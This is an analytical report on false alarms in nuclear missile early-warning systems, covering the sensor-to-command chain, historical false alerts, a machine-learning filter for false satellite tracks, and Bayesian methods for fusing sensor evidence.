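# Machine learning and false alarms in nuclear early warning

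## How missile warning works and where it goes wrong

A nuclear early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and staff that detect missile launches and judge whether they are an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union built such systems during the Cold War so that their leaders would learn of an attack before the first warhead landed, and the United States and Russia still run them. Both countries' systems have reported attacks that were not happening. Such a report counts as a false alarm when it reaches decision-makers or triggers alert measures, such as bomber crews starting their engines. The opposite error is a missed attack, in which the system fails to report a real attack in time.

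The United States began work on computers to sort warning data in the early 1950s, with the SAGE network for tracking Soviet bombers. More recently, Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposed training an algorithm on past false alerts so that it could quickly test a new alert and support the case for restraint if the evidence pointed that way. How much such an algorithm could help depends on where the error arises. For example, software that examines satellite signals cannot correct an error introduced later, when the warning message is relayed.

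### From the launch to the command post

A ballistic missile fires its engines for the first few minutes of flight and coasts the rest of the way. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust while the engines burn. Warning computers then compare the exhaust's infrared signature with those of earlier launches, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, an investigation by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar signals. A 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, lists aurora, solar glare and interference as the background against which operators must pick out a launch. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines the instruction closely, though later procedures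 may have replaced the instruction.

The satellite relays its signal to a ground station, where a computer analyses it, shows the result to an operator and generates a message to the command posts. According to Marsh's 1985 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a "quick look" report flags a possible launch within about 30 seconds. A fuller report follows over the next minute and a half, with the probable launch point and direction of flight. Software groups successive detections into a track and, when several satellites detect the same event, tries to merge their reports into one message.

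Software can create a false track by grouping a sequence of detections as a possible missile when there is none. Marsh describes how one launch can appear as two on the screen because the satellite and the radar place it at different spots. Debris can make four or five missiles look like thirty.

Ground radar detects a missile minutes later, once it has climbed above the radar's horizon. The radar tracks the object regardless of its heat and calculates where it will land. US practice calls for confirmation by both kinds of sensor, a rule known as dual phenomenology. In 1980, large radars in Greenland, England and Alaska scanned for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) coming over the pole, and the Pave Paws radars on the American coasts scanned for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs).

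All of this data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Three other posts also monitored events: the Pentagon's command centre, its alternate in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and Pave Paws sent data directly to all four posts. The remaining radars sent data only to NORAD, so the other posts received their radar evidence of an ICBM attack through NORAD.

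Staff at Cheyenne Mountain then tried to rule out harmless explanations. One centre telephoned the sensor sites to ask whether they had detected anything. Another compared the object with a catalogue of more than 4,000 objects already in space, a third reported solar activity, and an intelligence centre passed on relevant information, such as news of a scheduled test. NORAD's commander weighed the answers and stated high or low confidence that the threat was real.

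The equipment has changed a good deal since then, and the Space Force is now replacing the ground software with a system named FORGE. According to Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, FORGE already processes infrared data from two generations of satellites. It is meant to match satellite detections with ground radar, and to support the squadron responsible for strategic warning by early 2027.

### How many minutes each step leaves

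An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. An SLBM may take 9 to 12 minutes, or less if the submarine is close to the coast. The table shows the time left after subtracting Marsh's intervals from a 30-minute and a 12-minute flight.

| Step | Minutes the step takes | Minutes left, ICBM | Minutes left, SLBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects launch, first reports arrive | 2 | 28 | 10 |
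| Warning system rates it threat or no threat | 0.5 | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| Second sensor detects the missile | 3–7 | 20.5–24.5 | 2.5–6.5 |
| NORAD's commander gives his assessment | 0.5 | 20–24 | 2–6 |
| Time reserved to carry out a launch order | 3–6 | 14–21 | 0–3 |

The last row shows how much time the President has left, which is 14 to 21 minutes against ICBMs and zero to three minutes against missiles from a submarine. In Marsh's scenario, the submarine fires from about 1,000 miles away. If it fired from 500 miles, the President would have no time.

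These are estimates from 1985, and computers have surely shortened some of the steps. But the three steps in which people and machines process data add up to only three minutes. The wait for the second sensor lasts at least as long, and its length depends on the missile's path and the radar's position. Sankaran expects artificial intelligence to bring only incremental gains in speed because the existing system is already fast. New satellites in lower orbits may save more time, since the Space Force intends them to follow missiles after their engines stop.

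Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) also model Russia's decision time in *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear*. If Russian leaders wait for confirmation before deciding, they have between 2 and 20 minutes against ICBMs in the model, most likely 11. Against submarine missiles, the most likely value is practically zero.

### Three conferences

The command posts hold conference calls to determine what they are seeing, and more senior people join as the apparent danger increases. The conference names below are the ones used in 1979 and 1980, the period with the best public data.

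A Missile Display Conference connected the duty officers at the four posts, and any of them could call one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes how NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites while the Pentagon opened the conference. The director then told the others whether the launch threatened North America. If it might, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order first steps to protect the forces. A Missile Attack Conference would bring in the President.

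Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979, plus 78 on detections that might have threatened North America. In the first six months of 1980 there were 2,159 routine ones and 69 on possible threats. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) rounds the total to between 1,500 and 2,000 a year, which fits 1979 but is well short of 1980. (Barrett and colleagues give a range of 43 to 255 a year for 1977 to 1983, which makes sense only if it leaves out the routine calls.)

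Many routine conferences dealt with launches that threatened nobody, and staff also called one when they moved or reconfigured a sensor, so a routine conference did not mean that anyone feared an attack. Marsh attributes the growing number of conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for convening them, so the rise is poor evidence that the danger grew.

Over the eighteen months, about 3,850 display conferences yielded 147 possible threats and four Threat Assessment Conferences. No Missile Attack Conference had ever taken place. The people in the system filtered out nearly everything, but all four alarms that reached the senior officers were false. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, lists a fifth Threat Assessment Conference, on 6 June 1980, but the 2023 analysis treats that as a mistake.

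The duty controller at the Strategic Air Command could also order an alert on his own authority, sending bomber crews to their aircraft before any conference had met.

Hayes points out that no comparable public count exists for recent years. Real launches are certainly more frequent now. In the late 1980s, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD* put them at up to 600 a year. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at the Colorado base that runs the infrared satellites, and hundreds in a day during recent wars.

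### Two ways to be wrong

A classifier is software that sorts inputs into categories such as "missile" and "not a missile". It usually learns to do this from training data, which consists of examples that people have labelled. It gives each new input a score and reports a missile if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. A false positive is a harmless event that scores above the threshold, and a false negative is a missile that scores below it.

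Both errors concern a single input, so they differ from errors of the whole warning system. A false positive becomes a false alarm only if operators fail to catch it and it reaches decision-makers or triggers an alert. A false alarm can also occur without a false positive, for instance when the classifier correctly identifies a missile but people wrongly conclude that it is aimed at them.

Setting the threshold very high would reduce false alarms but miss more real missiles. Suppose that harmless events score 0 on average and missiles score 3, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so every threshold risks both false alarms and missed missiles. These numbers are invented, but the same trade-off arises wherever the two sets of scores overlap.

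| Threshold | False positives per 1,000 harmless events | Missiles missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 23 |
| 1.5 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 23 | 159 |
| 3 | 1 | 500 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 removes almost all the false positives but misses half the missiles. Marsh writes that one kind of error cannot become less likely without the other becoming more so. This is true as long as the sensors and software stay the same, but a change that widens the gap between the scores of missiles and those of harmless events can reduce one error without increasing the other. If missiles scored 4 on average instead of 3, a threshold of 2 would still give 23 false positives, but the number of missed missiles would fall from 159 to 23. A claim that new software has cut false alarms therefore can't be judged without knowing what happened to the number of missed missiles, since raising the threshold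 would also cut false alarms.

Where to set the threshold is partly a policy decision. According to the Strategic Command instruction, the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted but "can never be eliminated". American commanders overseas, who face short-range missiles with short flight times, have chosen to accept more false reports to get faster warning. For warning of a nuclear attack on North America, the instruction requires information that is both timely and unambiguous. Hayes doubts that real data often meets that standard, and the table suggests why meeting it would be hard.

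### Launch on warning

The harm a false alarm can do depends on how a state has prepared to respond to one. Under launch on warning, a state can fire its missiles after it detects an attack and before the attack lands. The argument for this posture is that missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable. If they will not survive an attack, leaders must "use them or lose them", in the phrase Marsh quotes.

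A state that plans to absorb a first strike before retaliating can wait half an hour and learn that an alarm is false when no warheads explode. Under launch on warning, the leader must decide before that evidence exists, so someone must detect the error within the 14 to 21 minutes shown in the table, or within three minutes or less in the submarine case. A missile also cannot be recalled after launch, unlike a bomber that takes off on a false alarm.

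Some authors reserve "launch on warning" for firing on thin evidence and "launch under attack" for firing on confirmed evidence, while others treat the two as the same thing. Barrett and colleagues model them separately, assuming that American leaders facing ICBMs would have 15 to 25.5 minutes to decide under launch on warning and 8 to 22.5 minutes under launch under attack. The low ends of these ranges differ by seven minutes and the high ends by three, which match Marsh's upper and lower limits for the wait between the first sensor and the second. The extra decision time seems to come from giving up the second sensor's confirmation, which is a bad trade-off if the first sensor is wrong. Marsh judged accidental war "not very probable" under launch under attack and significantly more likely under launch on warning.

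A state may also adopt the posture under pressure. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, saw evidence that both superpowers believed a serious crisis would force them to do so. The strategist Fred Iklé, whom Sankaran quotes, thought any witness who promised a totally reliable and safe version of it was a fool.

### Where the error enters

The four Threat Assessment Conferences of 1979 and 1980 happen to cover the three places in the chain where a false alarm can begin.

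Sensors sometimes mistake natural phenomena or harmless objects for missiles. On 3 October 1979, the radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile, with a predicted impact. In the best-known case, in 1983, Soviet satellites reported sunlight as American missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the warning. Sankaran attributes this decision largely to Petrov's gut feeling that nobody starts a war with five missiles.

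In other cases the sensors detect nothing unusual, but the computers carry false data. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that this might happen two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records before June 1980. False data caused two of the four conferences. On 9 November 1979, simulated attack data got into NORAD's live computer system and appeared as a mass raid. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip corrupted the messages NORAD sent to the other posts. GAO considered such failures preventable but was less hopeful about false indications of launches, since no system can cover every exception.

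In the remaining kind of false alarm, the missile is real but people or software mistake it for an attack. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the President's national security adviser that the "fan" of possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Cross-checking protects less against this error than against others, because satellites and radar can both detect a real launch. Analysts at RAND, the US research institute, have also raised this problem. In 1995 Russia's warning system identified a Norwegian research rocket as a possible Trident missile from a submarine, and the alarm reached the country's leaders, who decided against a counterattack. Barrett and colleagues rate the episode as roughly equal to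 a Missile Attack Conference, a call that the United States is not known to have ever held.

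## Training a classifier to reject false missile tracks

A trained classifier is most likely to help with errors that begin at the sensor, when software groups flashes of light or heat into a track that looks like a missile. The US Space Force has funded one for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), its main constellation of warning satellites. The defence company Northrop Grumman develops the classifier under the name False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. SBIRS succeeded the Defense Support Program, whose last two satellites the Space Force retired in September 2026 (Albon 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*).

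The idea won a Space Force competition with more than 80 entries. Kane likened it to a spam filter in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*. The comparison is apt because both learn from examples that people have sorted, and both do the most harm when they hide something real.

### What distinguishes a plume

Rocket exhaust contains hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, which emit strongly in certain infrared bands. The same gases in the lower atmosphere absorb those bands, so a sensor tuned to those bands receives little heat from the ground, and a plume grows brighter as the missile climbs above the thickest air. Sunlight reflected from high clouds also passes through little of that air, so glint can be as bright as a plume. The sensor can also detect large fires, and Albon mentions that the older satellites detected forest fires and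 volcanic eruptions.

Brightness in a single image is therefore a weak guide. How long the source lasts and how it moves are more useful.

| Source | Typical duration | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Missile plume | One to five minutes | Climbs and accelerates |
| Sun glint | Minutes or longer | Drifts slowly as the angle between sun, cloud and satellite changes |
| Fire | Hours or days | Stays in place |
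| Lightning | Under a second | Flashes jump around within a storm |
| Meteor | Seconds | Descends, often at well over 11 km per second |

These differences make most events easy to sort. Events are harder to sort when the data is incomplete or software links unrelated detections. For example, lightning flashes along a line of storms can resemble one moving object, and a short-range missile that burns for a minute beneath cloud may leave only a few detections. A single satellite measures direction but not distance, so it can't measure altitude directly. Software has to use a second satellite's view or assume that the object follows a known flight profile, and that assumption is risky if the object isn't a missile.

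### From archived tracks to a score

Training a track classifier requires an archive of past tracks, each labeled real or false. Northrop Grumman's web page *Ground Systems* describes a store of past SBIRS tracks of both kinds. The Space Force mentions "operational data logs", so the labels probably come from what operators concluded at the time. If so, the labels include any mistakes the operators made. A real launch that they dismissed would be labeled false, and training would push the classifier to dismiss similar launches.

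The next step is to turn each track into a list of numbers, known as features. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, writes that the algorithms use dozens of features, including motion, speed and altitude. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that they also include shape. Brightness over time would be another obvious choice, but neither the company nor the Space Force has published the full list.

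They haven't named the type of algorithm either. One of the simplest possibilities is logistic regression, which computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Each x is a feature, each w is the weight given to that feature, and b is a constant. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 3 gives 0.95. Training starts with arbitrary weights, computes a score for every archived track, and measures how far the scores are from the labels (1 for a missile, 0 for a false track). It then adjusts the weights to reduce the gap and repeats the scoring and adjustment many times. Decision trees and neural networks can also learn how features interact, for example that high speed suggests a missile only if the object is climbing.

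Training a classifier on missile tracks is particularly difficult because real ones are so rare. Sodders gives a ratio of 1,200 false tracks to each real event. At that ratio, a classifier that called every track false would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but would detect no real events. Developers therefore have to penalise missed launches much more heavily than false positives during training, or train the algorithm on a larger share of real tracks than occurs in use.

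Developers then test the classifier on tracks they kept out of the training data. Two satellites may record the same launch, and if one track goes into training and the other into the test, the classifier will look better than it is. Developers can also train on earlier years and test on later ones, which is harder for the classifier and closer to how the software will be used.

The last step is to set the threshold. A developer can always choose one just below the score of the lowest-scoring real track in the archive. Even a poor classifier will then reject no real tracks in that archive, so the only thing left to measure is how many false tracks it rejects. Northrop Grumman may have chosen its threshold differently, but if it used this method and reported results on the same tracks, its classifier was guaranteed to miss no real ones.

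The same classifier could be fairly harmless if the software only labels low-scoring tracks, but dangerous if it hides them. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the system would still show a doubtful track to the operator, who would make the decision. The Space Force describes it somewhat differently, promising to reduce the number of false events "presented to operators". If doubtful tracks stay on the screen with a label, an operator can catch a real missile that the classifier scored too low, but still has to look at every track. If the software hides them, the operator has less work but can't see a misclassified missile until another sensor detects it.

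### What an 80 per cent cut achieves

Precision and recall measure how well a classifier performs. Precision is the share of the tracks it reports as missiles that really are missiles. Recall is the share of real missiles that it reports, so a recall of 98 per cent means it misses 2 per cent of them.

Sodders reports a trial in which the software removed 80 per cent of false tracks without discarding a real event. Northrop Grumman claims 70 per cent on its own page. At 1,200 false tracks to one real launch, about 0.08 per cent of tracks are real. An 80 per cent cut leaves 240 false tracks per launch and raises precision, the share of tracks that are real, to about 0.4 per cent. A 70 per cent cut leaves 360 and raises it to about 0.3 per cent. For half of the remaining tracks to be real, the filter would have to remove 99.9 per cent of the false ones.

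It would be much harder to cut that many without also rejecting real missiles. In the earlier invented example, a threshold that removes 80 per cent of the harmless events misses 15 missiles in 1,000, and one that removes 99 per cent misses 250.

The effect on workload is more impressive. Sodders puts the number of potential missile events at more than 6,500 a month, or about nine an hour. If nearly all of them are false, an 80 per cent cut would leave fewer than two an hour. Reducing workload seems to be the project's main purpose. Anita McCorvey, the Space Force official who proposed it, wanted operators to have less to read and evaluate before they decide.

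The Space Force's figures don't fit together very well, however. At a ratio of 1,200 to 1, 6,500 events a month would include only about 65 real launches a year. European Security & Defence's *Detecting missile threats from space* (2023) quotes a satellite contractor who put the number of missile launches tracked at over 1,000 a year, and the six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift that Hayes cites would imply several thousand. The Space Force may define "real event" narrowly in its ratio, or the ratio may be based on raw tracks and the monthly total only on those that pass some earlier filter. While SBIRS was still coming into service, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported an official count of over 300 missile events and over 10,000 "events of interest" in a typical year.

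The table shows how much the choice of count matters. It assumes that no real launch is lost and that the older count's events of interest don't include the missiles.

| Basis of the count | False tracks per real launch | Precision before | Precision after an 80% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Force ratio | 1,200 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| 6,500 events a month, 1,000 launches a year | 77 | 1.3% | 6% |
| Older count of 10,000 events and 300 missiles | 33 | 2.9% | 13% |

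The filter looks about thirty times more precise in the last row than in the first, although the software is the same. In all three rows, most of the tracks that pass the filter are false, so operators would still need to check them.

An 80 per cent reduction in false tracks might reduce false alarms by much less than 80 per cent, although Sodders calls the 1,200 rejected events false alarms. A filter will mostly remove the tracks that look least like missiles, which operators would probably have dismissed anyway. The tracks that look most like missiles are the most likely to pass the filter, and these are the ones that could fool a crew and start a conference.

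### How strong the evidence is

The claim that the software discarded no real event rests on a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 tracks. Only the real tracks are relevant to measuring missed launches, and their number isn't public. If the sample had the same 1,200-to-1 ratio as the Space Force's operations, it held about 83 real tracks.

If the classifier misses each real launch independently with probability m, the chance that it misses none of n launches is (1 − m)ⁿ. With 83 launches, this chance is still 5 per cent when m is 3.5 per cent. A perfect result on 83 launches is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 1,000 real tracks, the limit would be 0.3 per cent. Because real tracks are rare, the developers may well have included extra ones, which would put the limit below 3.5 per cent.

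A miss rate of 3.5 per cent might be tolerable in a large attack if the misses were independent, because the system would still report nearly all of the missiles. But missiles of the same type leave similar tracks, so a classifier that rejects one of them may reject them all. Stengel said that the company would add new foreign weapons to the training data as countries developed them. That is sensible, but someone must first observe a new missile in flight or simulate it well.

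The only public figure for the filter's missed-launch rate is the claim of zero, and no independent test seems to have been published. All the figures originate with Northrop Grumman or the part of the Space Force that sponsored the work. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* repeats the higher figure for the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, has no separate entry for the filter.

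DOT&E's wider results are a reason to be cautious about developers' claims. In fiscal year 2025 the office had enough data to judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems, and rated four of them effective. Over the previous nine years it rated 89 of 167 effective. Most of these systems are aircraft, ships and weapons, so the ratings are weak evidence about this filter, but a good result in a developer's trial often doesn't carry over to realistic conditions.

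It is also unclear whether the filter has entered service. Sodders expected the Space Force to accept it for operational use by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2025, and Reim also reported that use would begin that year. No public confirmation seems to have followed, but this is only weak evidence of failure because the military often says little about changes to its warning software.

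NASA researchers have worked on a version of the same problem with civilian satellites. The American GOES weather satellites carry a lightning mapper that also records bright meteors, and the researchers trained a classifier to pick out the meteors. NASA publishes the detections, so outsiders can compare individual cases with other observations of the same meteor, which nobody outside the military can do for SBIRS.

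### FORGE and more sensitive sensors

The use of machine learning is more certain in FORGE, the new ground system for the warning satellites. The 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's data-processing software on 23 September 2025 and, according to Space Operations Command, was its first unit to use the system. SciTec (2025), which developed the software, advertises artificial intelligence and machine learning "throughout the stack", meaning at every stage from image processing onwards.

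Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, lists four parts of FORGE: the underlying framework, the processing software, a command-and-control system and the relay ground stations. The command promises better accuracy and faster detection. Neither the command nor SciTec gives a false-track rate or a missed-launch rate, and the DOT&E report has no entry for FORGE.

FORGE has probably not yet reached the squadron responsible for strategic warning. The Space Force plans to have it supporting that squadron by early 2027. SciTec promised four more major milestones within two years of the 2025 acceptance. According to Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite*, the latest milestone added data from a wide-field satellite launched in 2022. That widens the system's coverage, but the report doesn't mention a new squadron.

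The future of Northrop Grumman's filter is uncertain for another reason. Sodders wrote that the Space Force would insert it into the existing operational system, but FORGE is replacing that system's ground software. The accounts of FORGE's acceptance don't mention the filter. Someone may have moved it to FORGE, or SciTec's own software may do the same job.

SciTec also claims that FORGE makes the warning system much more sensitive, letting it detect fainter threats earlier and track them for longer. But a sensor that picks up fainter missiles also picks up fainter glints and fires. Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and gave this as a reason to use machine learning.

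The problem is likely to grow with the next generation of satellites. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space* quotes GAO as expecting their sensors to be more sensitive than those of SBIRS. The builders finished the first satellite in January 2026, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) expected it to launch no earlier than October 2026. If the new sensors produced five times as many false tracks, a filter that removed 80 per cent of them would leave operators with as many as before.

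This may be too pessimistic, because a more sensitive sensor also records more of each event, and longer tracks give a classifier more data. A source that looks like a missile after three detections might clearly be a glint after thirty. The Space Force has published no data that would show whether this benefit outweighs the extra false tracks.

### A missile is not always an attack

A classifier with perfect precision and recall would report every missile launch and nothing else. If the contractor's count is right, it would produce more than 1,000 reports a year, and so far none of them would have been of a nuclear attack on the United States.

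Such a classifier would have correctly reported the Soviet training launches of March 1980 and the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 as real launches, but it could not have determined their purpose from the exhaust. It would not have prevented the false alarms of June 1980, because there was no track to classify.

Training a second classifier to identify a nuclear attack directly is difficult because the archive contains thousands of launches but no nuclear attacks. Sankaran's proposal to train an algorithm on past false alerts has the same problem, since every example has the same label. An algorithm that always output "no attack" would classify every example correctly but miss a real attack.

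## Combining satellites, radars and other evidence

No archive contains sensor data from a nuclear attack, but warning staff can still estimate how likely an attack is. They can use test launches to learn how the sensors respond to missiles, and separately estimate how likely an attack was before any sensor data arrived. They can then combine the two using Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. The rule also shows how much a second sensor adds, which matters when staff combine data from several sensors into one estimate, a process called sensor fusion.

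### How one report changes the odds

*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats the probability of attack as a degree of belief, because sensors give only imperfect information. The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A probability of 20 per cent, for example, means odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of an attack are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is an attack than if there is none. Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, as long as the pieces are independent, meaning that a false report from one sensor doesn't make a false report from another more likely.

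The numbers in this example are invented. Something has triggered an alert, and before the staff check the satellite they put the odds of attack at 1 to 1,000. The satellite reports 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly reports an attack in 1 per cent of harmless alerts, so a positive report has a likelihood ratio of 95. The table shows the result, and how it changes when the staff then check a radar of the same quality.

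| Evidence | Ratio of the latest evidence | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite reports an attack | 95 | 9% |
| Radar also reports it, with independent errors | 95 | 90% |
| Radar also reports it, but repeats half of the satellite's errors | 1.9 | 15% |
| Radar is silent when it should detect the missiles | 0.05 | 0.5% |

The probability is only 9 per cent, even with such a good satellite, because at these odds there is only one real attack for every 1,000 harmless alerts, and the satellite would wrongly report about ten of those alerts as attacks.

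### Sources that share an error

The radar confirms 95 per cent of real attacks. If its errors are independent of the satellite's, it also confirms 1 per cent of the satellite's false alarms, so a confirmation is 95 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm. If the radar repeats half of the satellite's errors, that ratio falls to 1.9.

Adding supposedly independent sources doesn't help if one fault makes them all wrong at the same time, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose half of the satellite's false reports come from a computer fault that would also corrupt every other display. If the satellite and the radar both report an attack that isn't happening, the fault is almost certainly the reason, so a third display would show the attack too. The third report has a likelihood ratio of just under 1, and the probability of an attack stays at about 15 per cent.

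Warning systems have to guard against a simpler version of this problem, in which one report looks like two. According to the Strategic Command instruction that Hayes examines, sensors send the same message over a fast link and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and software deletes the duplicate.

Two displays that look different can also share a source. In 1980 the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command received data on submarine missiles directly from the sensors and again from NORAD, according to Hart and Goldwater. Both displays relied on the same satellites and radars, so comparing them could reveal a fault in the computers or communications but not a sensor error.

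### When silence is evidence

In the example, the probability of attack falls from 9 per cent to about 0.5 per cent if the radar detects nothing. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four past false alarms and says that in three of them, satellites that showed no sign of an attack were the reason for not responding.

But a sensor's silence is informative only once the sensor could have detected an attack. Before the missiles rise above the radar's horizon, the radar would be silent whether or not there was an attack, so the ratio is 1. If the radar would have detected half of all attacks by some later moment, its silence lowers the probability only to about 5 per cent. Staff therefore need to know what each sensor should be able to detect at any given moment, and software could calculate this quickly.

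A broken sensor also reports nothing, and commanders may treat the outage as a sign of attack. Barrett and colleagues cite the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD worried about sabotage and jamming and, in a crisis, would have counted an unexplained outage as evidence of an attack. This makes sense only if an attacker is much more likely to disable the sensor than the sensor is to fail by itself.

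In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, Barrett imagines that a Russian satellite detects flares near American missile fields, and then orbital debris hits the satellite and cuts off its signal. The operators would have one ambiguous detection and wouldn't know whether the lost signal was an accident or part of an attack.

### Where the prior comes from

The probability of attack after a given satellite report depends heavily on the prior odds of attack. At prior odds of 1 to 10, the report raises the probability to 90 per cent. At 1 to 100,000, it raises the probability to about 0.1 per cent, and a second independent report would raise it to only 8 per cent.

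One possible source is the record of past alarms. None of the 147 possible threats in Hart and Goldwater's count was an attack. If more than about 2 per cent of such events were attacks in the long run, there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 147. But 147 events are too few to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, and they come from eighteen months without a major nuclear crisis.

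A prior could also come from statistics on past wars. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* fits probability distributions to data on combat deaths. It rejects the power law, a common model of such deaths, as a prior when its total probability is unbounded, and finds that log-gamma or log-normal distributions fit the data. No past war has included a nuclear missile attack, so this approach has to extrapolate far beyond the data.

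Much of the prior probability of an attack comes from intelligence about the adversary. According to Blair, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two of the three justified high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, when strategic intelligence already provided one positive sign, a detection by either satellites or radars was enough.

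Bayes' rule gives this procedure some support. If a crisis raises the prior odds of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, one satellite report raises the probability of an attack to 90 per cent, the same as two independent reports in calm times. But a crisis may not justify a hundredfold increase, since there have been several crises and no nuclear attack. Intelligence that is wrong, or that an adversary has faked, also makes every false sensor report more convincing.

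### Raw data, features or verdicts

Software can combine sensor data at three levels. The first is merging raw measurements, such as infrared images from two satellites. Two views from different angles fix a plume's position in three dimensions, and a signal too faint for either satellite to report may stand out when the software adds the images. But the software has to align the measurements precisely in time and space, and the ground stations have to handle far more data. Infrared images and radar echoes are also too different to merge directly.

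In feature fusion, software extracts numbers from each sensor's data, such as burn time from the satellite and predicted impact point from the radar, and a single classifier uses all of them. The classifier can learn how the sensors' measurements relate, for example whether the object on radar is where the satellite's view of the plume suggests it should be. But training requires events that both sensors recorded, and the classifier needs a way to handle missing data when one sensor is out of service.

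Fusing verdicts means that each sensor's software decides separately whether there is a missile, and a rule combines the decisions. Engineers can test each part alone and find a faulty source more easily. However, a yes or no doesn't show how close the decision was.

The invented scores from the discussion of thresholds, which average 0 for harmless events and 3 for missiles, show how large this drawback is. Suppose there are now two such sensors with independent errors.

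| Method | False positives per 1,000 harmless events | Missiles missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, threshold of 2 | 23 | 159 |
| Two verdicts, both sensors must score above 1 | 25 | 45 |
| Two scores added, total must exceed 2.77 | 25 | 11 |

Combining separate verdicts from two sensors misses far fewer missiles than using one sensor, with about the same number of false positives. Adding the sensors' scores instead cuts the misses by another three-quarters, but the total doesn't show whether both sensors support the alarm. A total of 3 could mean 1.5 from each sensor, or 4.5 from one and −1.5 from the other, in which case only one sensor supports the alarm.

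### When several classifiers beat the best one

Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, shows that a majority is right more often than any one voter if each voter is right more often than wrong and the voters err independently. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

*Classification and Fusion of Two Disparate Data Streams and Nuclear Dissolutions Application* (Rao, Ma and He, 2022) applies the theorem to classifiers. If one classifier detects 70 per cent of real events and has a false-positive rate of 20 per cent, a majority vote of three such classifiers with independent errors would detect 78 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. A majority vote of nine would detect 90 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 2 per cent.

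A majority vote can do worse than the best member if the classifiers differ in quality. For example, suppose two of these 70 per cent classifiers vote alongside one that detects 95 per cent with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The majority detects only 89 per cent and has a false-positive rate of 4 per cent, because the two weak classifiers can outvote the strong one.

Chow's rule addresses this by giving better classifiers more weight. If a classifier detects a share D of real events and wrongly reports a share F of harmless ones, its weight is

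w = log [ D(1 − F) / ((1 − D)F) ].

The rule adds the weights of the classifiers that report an event and accepts the event if the total reaches the sum of log [(1 − F)/(1 − D)] over all the classifiers. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with even prior odds. It minimises the sum of the two error rates when the classifiers' errors are independent.

For nuclear warning, it is unrealistic to assume that attack and no attack are equally likely beforehand. In the worked example, the satellite and radar each have a weight of 7.5 (in natural logarithms) and the threshold is 6.0, so Chow's rule would declare an attack even if only one of them reported it. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 for an attack raise the threshold by 6.9 to 12.9, so both sensors would have to report an attack. An even higher threshold would make sense if launching by mistake is worse than failing to launch.

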